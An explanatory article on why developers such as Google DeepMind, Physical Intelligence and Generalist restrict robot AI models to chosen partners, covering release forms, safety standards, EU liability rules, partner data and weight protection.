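# Selective licensing of robot AI models: why developers share them only with chosen companies, and what that costs

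## Robot models and the ways to release them

Selective licensing of a robot AI model means its developer decides, company by company, who may use it. The developer could instead sell access to anyone who accepts its terms, publish the model for download, or keep it for its own robots. Most robots still repeat a fixed program or follow a remote operator, but laboratories now train large neural networks that work across many tasks and several robots, so these choices matter more. The main example is Gemini Robotics, a family of models from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Any developer can use the family's reasoning model over the internet. The newest model that moves a robot was open only to partner companies in November 2026, as UA.News reported in *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

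### One instruction, two models

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's head of robotics described a humanoid robot following the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the bin. Two kinds of AI model can share a job like this, with more conventional control software underneath them.

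An embodied-reasoning model takes in images, video and text and outputs text, which may be an answer, a plan or a call to other software. For the watering can, it would locate the can and the bin in the camera picture, split the job into steps (walk to the table, pick up the can, carry it over, place it in the bin), issue them one at a time, and check the video after each to decide whether to go on or try again. The model doesn't drive the motors itself, since a call to other software is just structured text that names a program and the values to run it with, and ordinary code then runs that program. Google DeepMind's current reasoning model also accepts audio but still outputs only text, according to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026).

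Checking a robot's progress on a task is difficult. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model assigned video frames to the right one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time in Google's own tests. It did better at finding the moment when a key event happens, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of about a second hardly matters when a watering can comes to rest in a bin, but it matters more in Hansen and Xu's example of a robot that has to stop pouring coffee.

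A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Google DeepMind makes a small one that runs on the robot itself. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists the inputs as text, images and proprioception (the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint positions) and the output as robot actions expressed as numbers. Given the step "pick up the watering can", a VLA keeps producing these numbers as new images arrive, until the can is off the table.

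The roles of the planner and the VLA overlap. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a VLA that can write itself short notes such as "move the gripper to the left" before it outputs a movement, and the robots got further on multi-step tasks with this feature on. Parada credits the watering-can walk to the VLA, so a job this short may not need a separate planner. The planner becomes useful when a job is long or depends on outside information. In the Gemini Robotics Team's example of packing a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, chooses the clothes, and sends the VLA instructions such as to pack the rain jacket.

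Both models rely on low-level controllers, the fast software that keeps the robot balanced, steers it around obstacles and limits how hard it pushes. In the On-Device 2 model card, Google DeepMind recommends combining these controllers with other layers of safety. The reasoning model provides semantic safety by recognising when an instruction is dangerous in context, such as emptying the watering can over a plugged-in lamp. The hardware needs functional safety of its own, such as an emergency stop that works whatever the AI outputs.

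What the VLA leaves to the controller also varies by model. On-Device 2 relies on the controllers for balance, according to its model card. The larger Gemini Robotics 2 shifts the robot's centre of gravity itself as the robot bends and walks, according to *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, on the Italian trade site Innovation Post.

### Why a new robot body usually means more training

A VLA's numerical output is specific to one embodiment, meaning a robot body with its own sensors, joints and hands. A simple two-fingered gripper needs little more than an opening width. The five-fingered hand that Parada describes on Apollo 2 has 22 degrees of freedom, so a command that closes the gripper won't work on it. Camera positions and arm lengths may also differ. Engineers therefore usually train the finished model further on examples from the new robot, a step known as post-training. Google DeepMind trained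 one earlier VLA only for ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, and then adapted it to a pair of Franka arms and to the Apollo humanoid.

Adapting a robot model takes little data by the standards of AI training. Google DeepMind (2025) said its first on-device model needed 50 to 100 demonstrations to learn a new kind of task, and Parada says the 2026 version needs a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed body. As the training hours per task increased, the 2026 model's success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot, which was not in its training data before post-training, and from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 arm. The older version reached at most 33.3% on the Dexmate and 6.7% on the SO101. These are Google DeepMind's own measurements, and even at its best the 2026 model failed about a quarter of the time on the Dexmate and almost half the time on the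 SO101.

One exception is the Gemini Robotics 1.5 VLA, which controls ALOHA, the Franka arms and Apollo from a single checkpoint (one saved version of the trained model) without robot-specific post-training. However, its training data included all three robots, so the result does not remove the need for post-training on robots missing from that data.

A reasoning model mostly avoids the problem because its output is text. Hansen and Xu connected their model to Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, by giving the model a list of Spot's existing functions for walking and moving its arm. They also show the same model coordinating an Apollo 2 and a pair of Franka arms. To switch robots, a developer rewrites the list and perhaps the prompt, but someone still has to supply the software that moves the robot.

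This difference affects how a developer can release each model. A customer of a reasoning model needs little more than a service that answers queries over the internet. A company that builds a new robot body needs some way to post-train the VLA for it, so the developer must either run the training or hand over a checkpoint. Delay is another reason to run a VLA locally. Gemini Robotics 2.5, the newest VLA, runs on cloud servers and responds with some lag, UA.News reports. Google DeepMind built the on-device version for robots that cannot depend on a network. Users therefore have the most reason to want their own copies of the models that move robots, and copies are the hardest form of release for a developer to control.

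### From in-house use to open weights

Much of the vocabulary for these choices comes from debates about language and image models. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a developer who gives away a trained model's file cannot take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on. The developer can instead let people use the model without giving them the file, which Shevlane calls structured access. This approach combines controls on use (who may use the model, and for what purpose) with controls on modification and copying, since a user who can retrain the model can train the restrictions away. Shevlane thought that both kinds of control work far better when the model stays on a server than when it runs on the user's machine. An early example of structured access was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which approved users reached through an online interface.

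A year later, Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control. Solaiman treated gating, the choice of who gets access, as a separate decision from the technical form of release. A developer can gate a hosted model or a downloadable one, although Solaiman considered gated downloads unreliable because recipients share files. The weights (trained parameters) of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

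The table adapts these ideas to robot models. An API is an interface through which customers send inputs to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | Who can inspect or modify it | Can the developer withdraw access? | What the developer can see of its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house only | The developer's own staff | The developer's own staff | No outside access exists | All of it |
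| Selected partners | Companies that the developer picks | The developer; partners as far as the contract and tools allow, often including post-training | Yes for a hosted model; for a local copy, mainly by contract or a technical lock | Inputs and outputs of a hosted model; for a local copy, mostly what the partner reports |
| Waitlisted API | Applicants whom the developer admits | The developer; users control prompts and connected tools, and can post-train only if the API offers it | Yes, account by account | Inputs, outputs and what applicants disclosed about themselves |
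| Public API | Anyone who accepts the terms | As for a waitlisted API | Yes, for one account or for everyone | Inputs and outputs, often with less knowledge of the user |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone | No | Almost nothing |

Access for selected partners varies most because it depends heavily on where the model runs. For example, according to Google DeepMind's *Safari SDK* page, the software kit for Gemini Robotics covers getting a checkpoint, uploading data, fine-tuning the model and downloading the result, and most of this requires membership of Google's tester programme. An outside company with a downloaded checkpoint can do more to the model than any customer of a public API can. The table's order therefore holds for the number of users but not for the depth of their access. A developer can try to lock a local copy against inspection and further training, but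 Shevlane regards such methods as the weaker option.

Robots also limit what the developer can see through an API. Google can in principle log the images its reasoning model receives and the text it produces, but if that text triggers another company's VLA, the log does not include the resulting movement.

One model can also be released in two ways at once. Any developer can use Gemini Robotics ER 2 through Google's public API, while Google Cloud, on its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* page, tells customers of its enterprise platform to ask their account team for early access.

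A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in its Frontier AI Trends Report that the developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, control who has access or withdraw the model. This can appeal to users, because the provider cannot change or retire a model they already hold.

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's availability from its accessibility, since a developer may publish a model that few people have the money, skill or documentation to use. Their example is Meta's open-weight language model Llama 3.1 405B, which at the time required at least $200,000 of graphics chips to run locally, even in a compressed format. VLAs that run on a robot's own computer must be far smaller, so chips are less of an obstacle. But the user also needs the robot and usually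 demonstrations for post-training, which the download doesn't include.

In all these schemes, the developer decides who gets access. Shevlane acknowledged that outside bodies or governments could decide instead, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators administer the tiers. Developers have made this decision for the robot models released so far.

### Licence, test access and research agreement

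People use "licensing" loosely for arrangements that create different obligations. A paid licence lets a company use the model in its business for a fee, usually for a stated purpose and period, and the company can hold the developer to the contract. Free test access lets an outside organisation try a model that is not on general sale. The developer gets feedback in return and typically promises little about how long the access will last or whether the tester may release a product that uses the model. Under a joint research agreement, both sides contribute. A robot maker might provide machines, engineers and recorded movements, and the agreement sets out who may use the results.

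Google's own terms do not match these exactly. The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026) mentions "early-access partners" alongside "trusted testers", Google's name for outside organisations that get access to a model before its public release. Innovation Post lists Agile Robots, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics as research partners, separately from the testers and from an accelerator programme for start-ups. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page describes research partnerships with hardware makers and a separate waitlist for companies that want to test the models. These labels do not show whether either side pays the other, or whether a company may use the model in a customer's factory. "Selective access" is the safer general term because it implies only that the developer chose who could use the model.

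Contract terms also apply to the more open releases in the table. Anyone can sign up for Gemini Robotics ER 2, but its model card prohibits safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transportation and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Publishers of open weights also set conditions, but these are harder to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly prohibited it. Meta had no account to close, whereas Google can close an API customer's account if it finds out that the customer has broken the rules.

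## Who has been given access to which robot models

The split between Google DeepMind's public reasoning model and its restricted VLAs dates from September 2025. The table lists the releases from the family's launch in March 2025 to November 2026 and the access Google offered to each at the time.

| Date | Model | Type | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 | Gemini Robotics | VLA | Partners and trusted testers |
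| 12 March 2025 | Gemini Robotics-ER | Reasoning | Trusted testers |
| 24 June 2025 | Gemini Robotics On-Device | VLA that runs on the robot | Trusted testers |
| 25 September 2025 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Reasoning | Any developer, through a public API |
| 25 September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | VLA | "Select partners" |
| April 2026 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Reasoning | Update to the reasoning model that was already public |
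| 30 July 2026 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Reasoning | Any developer, through a public API |
| 30 July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2 | VLA | "Early-access partners" |
| 30 July 2026 | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | VLA that runs on the robot | Trusted testers |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | VLA | Google's robotics partners |

### Testers only, March to September 2025

At the launch, Parada's *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* named four trusted testers for the reasoning model: Agile Robots, a German maker of robot arms; Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid for warehouse work; Boston Dynamics; and Enchanted Tools, a French maker of service robots. Apptronik had a separate partnership with Google to build humanoids with Gemini 2.0, the general-purpose model that both robot models are built on.

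It is unclear who had the VLA at this stage. Parada linked the four testers only to the reasoning model, but according to Google's *Gemini Robotics and Gemini Robotics-ER are two new Gemini models*, partners and trusted testers were trying both models. Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025) listed the same four companies without linking them to either model.

The reasoning model was probably the easier one for an established robot maker to try. Parada said roboticists could connect it to their existing low-level controllers, so a company like Boston Dynamics could test it without replacing its own software for walking and balance.

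In June 2025 Google added a vision-language-action (VLA) model that testers could run on their own robots and train further. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, invited developers to sign up to the trusted-tester programme for the model and its software kit. The kit let testers try the model in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

Parada called On-Device the first VLA that Google had made available for fine-tuning, so testers could adapt it themselves, but nobody outside Google could yet retrain the stronger Gemini Robotics model. Google compared the two on seven dexterous tasks, such as zipping a lunch box and pouring salad dressing, after training each on fewer than 100 examples. The larger Gemini Robotics model succeeded about 80% of the time and On-Device about 68%.

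Parada wrote that Google was "initially" releasing On-Device to testers, to learn how people used it and how safe it was. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) described the users as "a select group of trusted testers". Thirteen months later, Google DeepMind repeated the phrase in the card for On-Device 2 and added that the model goes "only to Trusted Testers".

Both on-device VLAs build on Gemma, which Google DeepMind lists among its open models. Anyone can download Gemma, so Google is mainly withholding what it added, including the training on robot sensor readings and movements.

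### The public reasoning model

Google opened its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, to the public on 25 September 2025. Developers could use it through the Gemini API in Google AI Studio, a website for building with Google's models (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*). Google's developer guide, *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, described it as the first broadly available Gemini Robotics model, although it was still a preview.

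Developers had been able to use an earlier version of ER 2 for ten months when the model was announced in July 2026. Some accounts date the public opening to 2026, perhaps because Hansen and Xu described ER 2 in the announcement as "now publicly available".

In one example from the developer guide, the developer gives ER 1.5 a photograph of a kitchen and asks it to point to the dish soap, the dish rack, the tap, the rice cooker and a unicorn, leaving out anything that isn't in the picture. For each object it finds, the model gives vertical and horizontal coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The developer combines these points with readings from the robot's 3D sensors to find where each object is in the room. Ordinary planning software then works out how to move the arm there.

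A developer with a standard arm and gripper can build a working robot this way without a VLA from Google. But a point in a picture isn't enough for a task like sealing a ziplock bag, which depends on how the fingers move and how the plastic bends. The restricted Gemini Robotics 2 VLA sealed the bag 40% of the time on an Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands, according to test results that Innovation Post reported.

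Developers can also connect the public model to another company's VLA. Hansen and Xu say ER 2 can hand over movement to any VLA, and they published the code for their demonstration with Boston Dynamics' Spot. A start-up still on Google's waitlist can therefore use Google's planner with a movement model from another source. The start-up would have to find that model and adapt it to its own robot, which is often the harder part of the work.

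### More than 100 testers and three research partners

By July 2026 Google DeepMind was working with more than 100 selected testers, from large industrial-automation companies to new start-ups, Innovation Post reported. Their access may differ widely, and the figure does not show how many have the VLA that controls a whole humanoid, how many have only the smaller on-device model, or how many have gone beyond a trial.

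Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots have a closer relationship with Google. In September 2025, Apptronik was the only outside company Parada thanked in the acknowledgements. Boston Dynamics reached an agreement with Google DeepMind in January 2026, and Agile Robots did so in March. Parada thanked all three as partners in the July 2026 announcement. Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots had both tested the reasoning model before becoming research partners. The other two testers from the launch, Agility Robotics and Enchanted Tools, are not among the research partners that Innovation Post lists, though they may still be testers.

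On its *Gemini Robotics 2* page, Google DeepMind describes its research partnerships as joint work on "the next generation of humanoid and general-purpose robots". This involves more than testing a finished model, because the robot maker and the model developer can adapt their products to each other. For example, Google demonstrated whole-body control on Apptronik's Apollo 2. A company that receives only a checkpoint would have to do more of that adaptation itself.

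Apptronik's access has also led to work in factories. Google, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz put Apollo 2 robots on working car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The robots took metal brackets from supply bins and placed them in trays in the order the cars on the line needed them. Google's reasoning model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The reported success rate was 96%, but this was a proof of concept, and the companies may not yet have agreed on any commercial use.

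Ordinary testers also have some influence on the models. Parada wrote in September 2025 that real uses from the tester programme had inspired benchmarks for ER 1.5. A company in the programme could therefore affect what Google measured before other developers had access to the model.

Google's labels don't reliably show how close a company is to the project. In July 2026 Parada wrote that "early-access partners" could use On-Device 2, while the model card from the same day restricted it to trusted testers. The labels also don't show who has the newest VLA. UA.News reported that Google had given Gemini Robotics 2.5 to partners "including" Agile Robots, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, and IT之家 reported that it was open to Google's robotics partners. Either description could cover a few robot makers or many of the 100 testers.

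Google has only a small number of known partners for the technology, but Parada told The Next Web (*Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*) that the company wants to build an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". Google DeepMind also says version 2.5 can control any type of robot, from tabletop machines to full humanoids. A robot maker still needs Google's approval to test this on its own machine.

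### How to apply, and what users must accept

A company that wants to test the models shares "a few details" and joins a waitlist, according to the *Gemini Robotics 2* page. In its invitation on another page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind warns that Google has not tested the models on every make of robot and that the user is responsible for operating both the models and the equipment safely. An applicant with an unusual robot may therefore be the first to run the model on that kind of machine.

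On the same page, Google DeepMind describes a feature that stops the robot when a person enters its working area. The company says the feature is ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A tester that needs a certified protective stop must therefore get it from other equipment.

In June 2025 Parada also recommended that developers run Google's semantic-safety benchmark on the complete robot system and deliberately try to make it behave unsafely, but she did not make this a condition of access.

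Users of the public reasoning model don't need Google's approval, but they must accept its terms. Developers who use AI Studio or the Gemini API accept the additional terms for that API, and enterprise customers accept those of Google Cloud. In the ER 2 model card, Google DeepMind adds two conditions for robotics. Users must "use discretion" before they put the models into production, commercial or public settings, and they may not use them for safety-critical work, where "safety protocols are vital" and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage.

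It isn't clear how these two conditions fit together. The first seems to allow careful commercial use, but a broad reading of the second would rule out much of it, since almost any robot strong enough to be useful can hurt someone or break something. Under a narrower reading, which would depend on how vital the safety protocols are, a robot that folds laundry inside a fenced area might be acceptable, while one that lifts hospital patients would not. The card gives no example of a factory robot, so a developer who wants to use one must interpret the wording or ask Google.

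The wording matters for the Mercedes-Benz trial because Google's reasoning model kept track of work on an active car production line, where safety protocols are presumably important. Google took part in the trial and may have agreed separate terms with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz. If so, partners can get permission for uses that the public terms might forbid, but their contracts are not public.

The model card for On-Device 2 has no similar ban. Google DeepMind says it mainly tested two-armed robots that stand in one place and handle objects. Risks from robots that travel around or move their whole bodies fall outside the model's scope. The company also warns that the model has trouble with unfamiliar tasks and with robots that have many joints. These are technical limits, so a tester that ignores them has not necessarily broken a rule, though its agreement with Google may contain stricter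 conditions.

Google has not published whether or how much partners pay, or how it chooses among applicants. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether a tester may sell a product that relies on the VLA, whether Google may train future models on the tester's data, or how much notice Google must give before it ends access. These terms could matter more to a start-up than the model's test scores, because a product built on the VLA might have to be redesigned if access ended.

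Google has not given a date for a wider release of any VLA. In 2025, Parada used the word "initially" when describing the restriction on the on-device model, which suggested that it was temporary, but Google released the next version under the same restriction.

### The Physical Intelligence and Generalist waitlists

Two other developers, the robotics start-ups Physical Intelligence and Generalist, have started similar schemes. On 13 October 2026 both opened waitlists for API access to their best robot models, according to Understanding Robots, a site that covers the industry. Several companies already had access through private partnerships with one developer or the other, and the waitlists give other companies a standard way to request it.

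A Physical Intelligence customer uploads data from its own robot, then starts a fine-tuning run on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. When the run finishes, the robot sends its camera images and other sensor readings to the adapted model over the internet and receives actions to carry out. The customer never holds the model's weights.

Physical Intelligence therefore keeps the usual controls of a hosted model, and its servers handle the robot's movements as well as its camera images. But the customer's robot then depends on those servers and on a network connection.

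On its application form, Physical Intelligence asks how many hours of teleoperation data the applicant has collected for its task, meaning recordings of a person steering the robot remotely. Such data may not exist anywhere else, since the applicant may be the only company attempting that task with that robot. Generalist asks what kind of robot the applicant has and includes underwater robots among the options. Its form doesn't mention fine-tuning, though Understanding Robots expects that Generalist's models would also benefit from it.

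If Physical Intelligence uses applicants' answers about data to choose customers, companies that already own robots and have paid people to operate them will have an advantage. The form alone doesn't show whether it does, and the company could instead use the answers to plan its computing needs or decide how much help an applicant requires.

Physical Intelligence's existing partners have used its models for work that includes scooping dirt on a construction site, harvesting strawberries, portioning ingredients in commercial kitchens and helping to feed cows on a dairy farm. Most of the applications in its announcement, in Japan, Switzerland and the United States, ran through the cloud. The company acknowledged that some customers had network problems.

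Such problems are more serious for a robot than for a chatbot. Understanding Robots warns that even a half-second delay could cause a safety incident. Another robot maker, Sunday Robotics, moved its software from cloud servers onto its humanoid after finding that unstable home Wi-Fi harmed its performance. Physical Intelligence and Generalist both ask applicants whether they need to run the model locally. If either company agrees, it will have less control over the model, as Google has over its on-device VLA.

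Another start-up, Dream Labs, offers an API that requires no fine-tuning, but only for fixed robots with two arms. Customers who have other robots or need higher performance can use its fine-tuning service. Perceptron and General Intuition made related announcements around the same time.

Physical Intelligence was not yet charging its partner companies for API access, according to Leo Su, a newsletter writer cited in Understanding Robots. If so, its scheme was still closer to free testing than to a paid licence, even though some partners were already using the models for real work. Understanding Robots also said it was unclear whether Physical Intelligence or Generalist would ever open its API to the public, and noted that Google was still restricting some of its robot models after a year and a half.

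## The case for giving access only to selected partners

Google's release announcements explain the restrictions on only one of its VLAs, the small on-device model. Parada said in 2025 that this model was going to testers first so that Google could learn about its use and safety. Parada gave no reason for withholding the larger VLA when the reasoning model became public that September, or for restricting the July 2026 models. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) also mentions no reason for restricting Gemini Robotics 2.5.

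Most of the case for selective access has to come from Google's technical documents, other companies' statements, and inference. A reason no developer has stated may still be good, but it isn't evidence of Google's motives.

### A model that is safe on one robot may not be safe on another

The main safety argument is that a VLA's behaviour depends on the body it controls. A small arm that swings too far might knock over a cup, while the same mistake on an adult-sized humanoid could knock over a person. Post-training also changes the model, so Google's earlier tests may not apply to the version a customer uses.

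The model card for On-Device 2 supports this argument, although Google DeepMind doesn't give it there as a reason for restricting access. The company tested safety on "specific physical embodiments", measuring how often the robot collided with things, how well it moved, and how it coped with situations unlike its training data. The card leaves mobile and whole-body robots out of scope, so a company that mounts the model on a wheeled base would have little evidence from Google about that robot's safety.

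Google DeepMind also notes in the card that a model which outputs only actions avoids most of the usual risks of generated text. But the developer also loses a way to check for danger. A chatbot provider can screen each answer on its own server and block instructions for making a weapon. A list of joint positions may be harmless or dangerous depending on how heavy the arm is and who is standing next to it, and the list doesn't include that information. A developer that selects its users can at least ask about the robot and the workplace first. This last point is an inference, since the card doesn't cover how Google chooses testers.

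### Safety standards apply to the whole installation

Industrial robot makers and their customers follow an international safety standard, ISO 10218. Its 2025 revision was the first major one in 14 years, and the US adopted it that September as R15.06-2025 (Reichwein, 2026, *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*). The revision dropped the term "collaborative robot", which manufacturers had used for arms designed to work near people, and treats collaboration as a property of the application rather than the robot. An arm that is safe when handing sponges to a worker may be unsafe when handing over knives.

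Part 1 of the standard covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it. Part 2 covers the application, which includes the gripper, the objects the robot handles, the fences or sensors around it and the people nearby. The integrator, the company that installs the robot for a particular job, assesses the risks of the whole application. According to Reichwein, even if only the gripper changes, the new one presses with a different force, so the integrator has to work out again where it could trap a hand, and then recheck the guards and the timing of the emergency stop.

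A company that makes only the model can't do this assessment, because it doesn't know the gripper, the guards or the layout. Google could test a VLA on thousands of tasks and still be unable to certify that a robot sorting brackets in one Mercedes-Benz plant is safe. Admission to a partner programme doesn't certify the robot either, but the developer can choose partners with the staff and equipment to do the assessment, and those partners can ask the developer how the model tends to fail.

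The argument is more persuasive for humanoids. ISO 10218 is written for machines that stay upright by themselves, but a walking robot can fall over if its controller stops working. Reichwein writes that ISO 25785-1, the standard for robots that have to balance, was still a working draft when Google announced whole-body control in July 2026. Apptronik and Boston Dynamics design humanoids and know how their machines fall, so without a published standard to follow, they are probably safer first users than a company that has just bought its first humanoid.

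Reichwein runs an advisory firm in this field, so he stands to benefit if people believe safety assessment is scarce and valuable. His account of the standard is also a little too strong. He writes that it rules out safety as a property of a robot, but Part 1 of the standard still sets requirements for the robot itself.

Reichwein's proposed remedy also weakens the case for choosing users. He wants a simple layer beneath the AI model that contains no AI and can block any movement outside fixed limits. If an integrator has installed such a layer, it matters less which model sits above it or how the integrator got it. Partners and non-partners would need the same layer and the same assessment, so the standards alone are no reason to prefer a partner scheme to a public one.

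### Liability for injuries

Google's announcements don't mention liability, so this reason is an inference. Liability may soon matter more in the European Union, where a new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server. The 1985 directive that this one replaces doesn't mention software, which left it unclear whether software was covered.

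If a humanoid that uses a licensed VLA breaks a worker's arm, the worker can claim against the robot's manufacturer. If a defect in the VLA made the robot defective, the worker can also claim against the VLA's developer. The developer's terms of service can't exclude the worker's claim, although the developer and the manufacturer can generally agree between themselves who bears the cost. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company can't use it to recover losses from a stopped production line.

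These rules give a developer reasons to choose its customers carefully. A component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions it received from the product's manufacturer. The developer can prove this more easily if it knows the robot and has records of the post-training. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A developer may also prefer customers that carry insurance and can promise to cover its losses, which would favour large robot makers over start-ups.

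The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university laboratory that publishes a VLA would probably qualify, but a company that publishes weights to attract buyers for its chips or cloud service might not. A robot maker that builds a free model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects despite the exemption. Free test access isn't automatically exempt, because a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it.

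It's unclear how courts will apply these rules to VLAs. For example, a customer that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can count as its manufacturer, but courts might or might not treat post-training as such a modification. A cautious developer could respond by limiting access until courts have decided the first cases, or by moving post-training onto its own servers, where it can at least record what changed.

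### Why a robot API takes more work than a text API

Unlike the developer of a text model, a robot developer usually can't offer every customer much the same service, because customers' machines and jobs differ so much. Understanding Robots also points out that far fewer of those jobs appear in the training data.

Physical Intelligence writes in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that before offering its API, it wanted to know whether its models could handle a wide range of industries and machines, and how easily outside developers could use the API to improve a robot's performance step by step. To answer the first question, it worked closely with companies that were already deploying robots. Physical Intelligence gives this as a reason for starting with partners, but doesn't say that access should remain limited to them.

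The resulting service removes only some of the work. 中村 (2026) writes in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* that the customer must still connect and tune the robot, test it on site and deal with its failures. If a laundry robot keeps failing to grip clothes, someone has to notice the pattern, record more examples of gripping and retrain the model. A customer that can't do this will need help from the developer's engineers.

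Chinese developers of robot models face similar problems, according to 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*. Customers may want the model on their own machines, and developers end up delivering it project by project. They also have to agree with each customer on how to handle the data and who must show that the finished system meets the customer's requirements. Each project takes staff time, so a developer with a small team has to turn some customers away.

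In the Mercedes-Benz trial, a few weeks of additional training prepared the robot for a single job. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved a great deal over that time and then moved to the factory with very little loss of performance, Infobae reports. Adapting a model to a new robot may take only hours, but getting the robot ready for a working production line evidently took longer. Supporting more than 100 testers with different robots and different jobs could keep a large team busy.

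Limited staff can justify a waiting list or a support fee, but not refusing a customer who asks for no help. A developer could restrict public access to a few standard robots, much as Dream Labs limits its ready-to-use API to fixed two-armed robots. The need for help may also shrink as the models improve. 钛媒体 reports that π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, matched the company's specialised models on several tasks and did reasonably well on tasks it had not trained for.

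### What partners offer in return

Google makes the software for these robots but not the robots, as The Next Web notes. It bought Boston Dynamics, a leading robot maker, in 2013 and sold it in 2017, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025). Now it depends on other companies for most of the robots its models control. The supply of those robots is also becoming a political issue. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the US had just moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, and many of the machines that could run Google's software come from China.

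As a close partner, Boston Dynamics would give Google robots and a possible route into factories. Under their January 2026 agreement, the two companies planned joint research at both their sites with a new fleet of Atlas humanoids, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas*. They intended to start with the car industry, and Boston Dynamics' majority shareholder is the carmaker Hyundai.

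Boston Dynamics wanted a development partner in return. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour for Atlas, said the company needed help to "establish new kinds" of vision-language-action (VLA) model for robots as complex as Atlas. A public API gives customers the current model, but their engineers have no say in designing the next one.

Partners can also supply data, which is scarce in robotics. Semafor contrasts robotics with chess, where an AI system can study millions of downloaded games. Robots can practise in simulation, but a skill that works there may fail on a real machine. A company whose robots already work for paying customers collects the kind of recordings that a simulation can't reproduce.

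Some evidence suggests that these recordings improve the models. Weave Robotics, whose machines fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, compared two versions of Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model. Both received post-training for the job, but Physical Intelligence had also included Weave's data in one version's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general skills. That version had 42% fewer repeated missed grasps per load and needed 50% fewer human interventions, according to Physical Intelligence (2026).

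A second partner, Ultra, uses robots to pack online orders in warehouses. It similarly reported that they packed more items per hour when pre-training included its own data. Ultra also has people take over remotely when the model gets stuck, and these interventions produce new data for the next version.

Weave and Ultra wrote these accounts for Physical Intelligence's website, and each company measured only its own task. The results suggest that a partner's data helps that partner, but they don't show that laundry recordings help a robot that picks strawberries. Physical Intelligence would need data from one task to help with others in order to build what Understanding Robots calls a "data moat", where each partner's experience improves the model for everyone and competitors can't catch up.

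The value of real-world data is also an argument for admitting more companies. Physical Intelligence wrote in its API announcement, as quoted by Understanding Robots, that "the more our models are used, the more we learn how to improve them". A developer that believes this should want its models on as many working robots as it can support. It would have less reason to admit applicants without a robot, who would lose little by waiting.

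### Protecting the weights

A developer that has spent heavily on a model doesn't want competitors to copy it. Understanding Robots notes that weights on a robot are difficult to secure even when the developer builds the hardware. If another company builds the robot, it may be able to extract them easily. By choosing its partners, the developer limits the number of copies and knows whom to suspect if one leaks. This reason is an inference about the industry and does not come from Google.

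A competitor could learn even from a hosted model, for example by sending it many camera images and instructions, recording the movements it returns, and training its own model to imitate them. Understanding Robots lists this risk as one incentive for leading developers to restrict access to their APIs. A waitlist lets them turn away obvious rivals, though a rival could still get access through a customer.

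### The Android comparison

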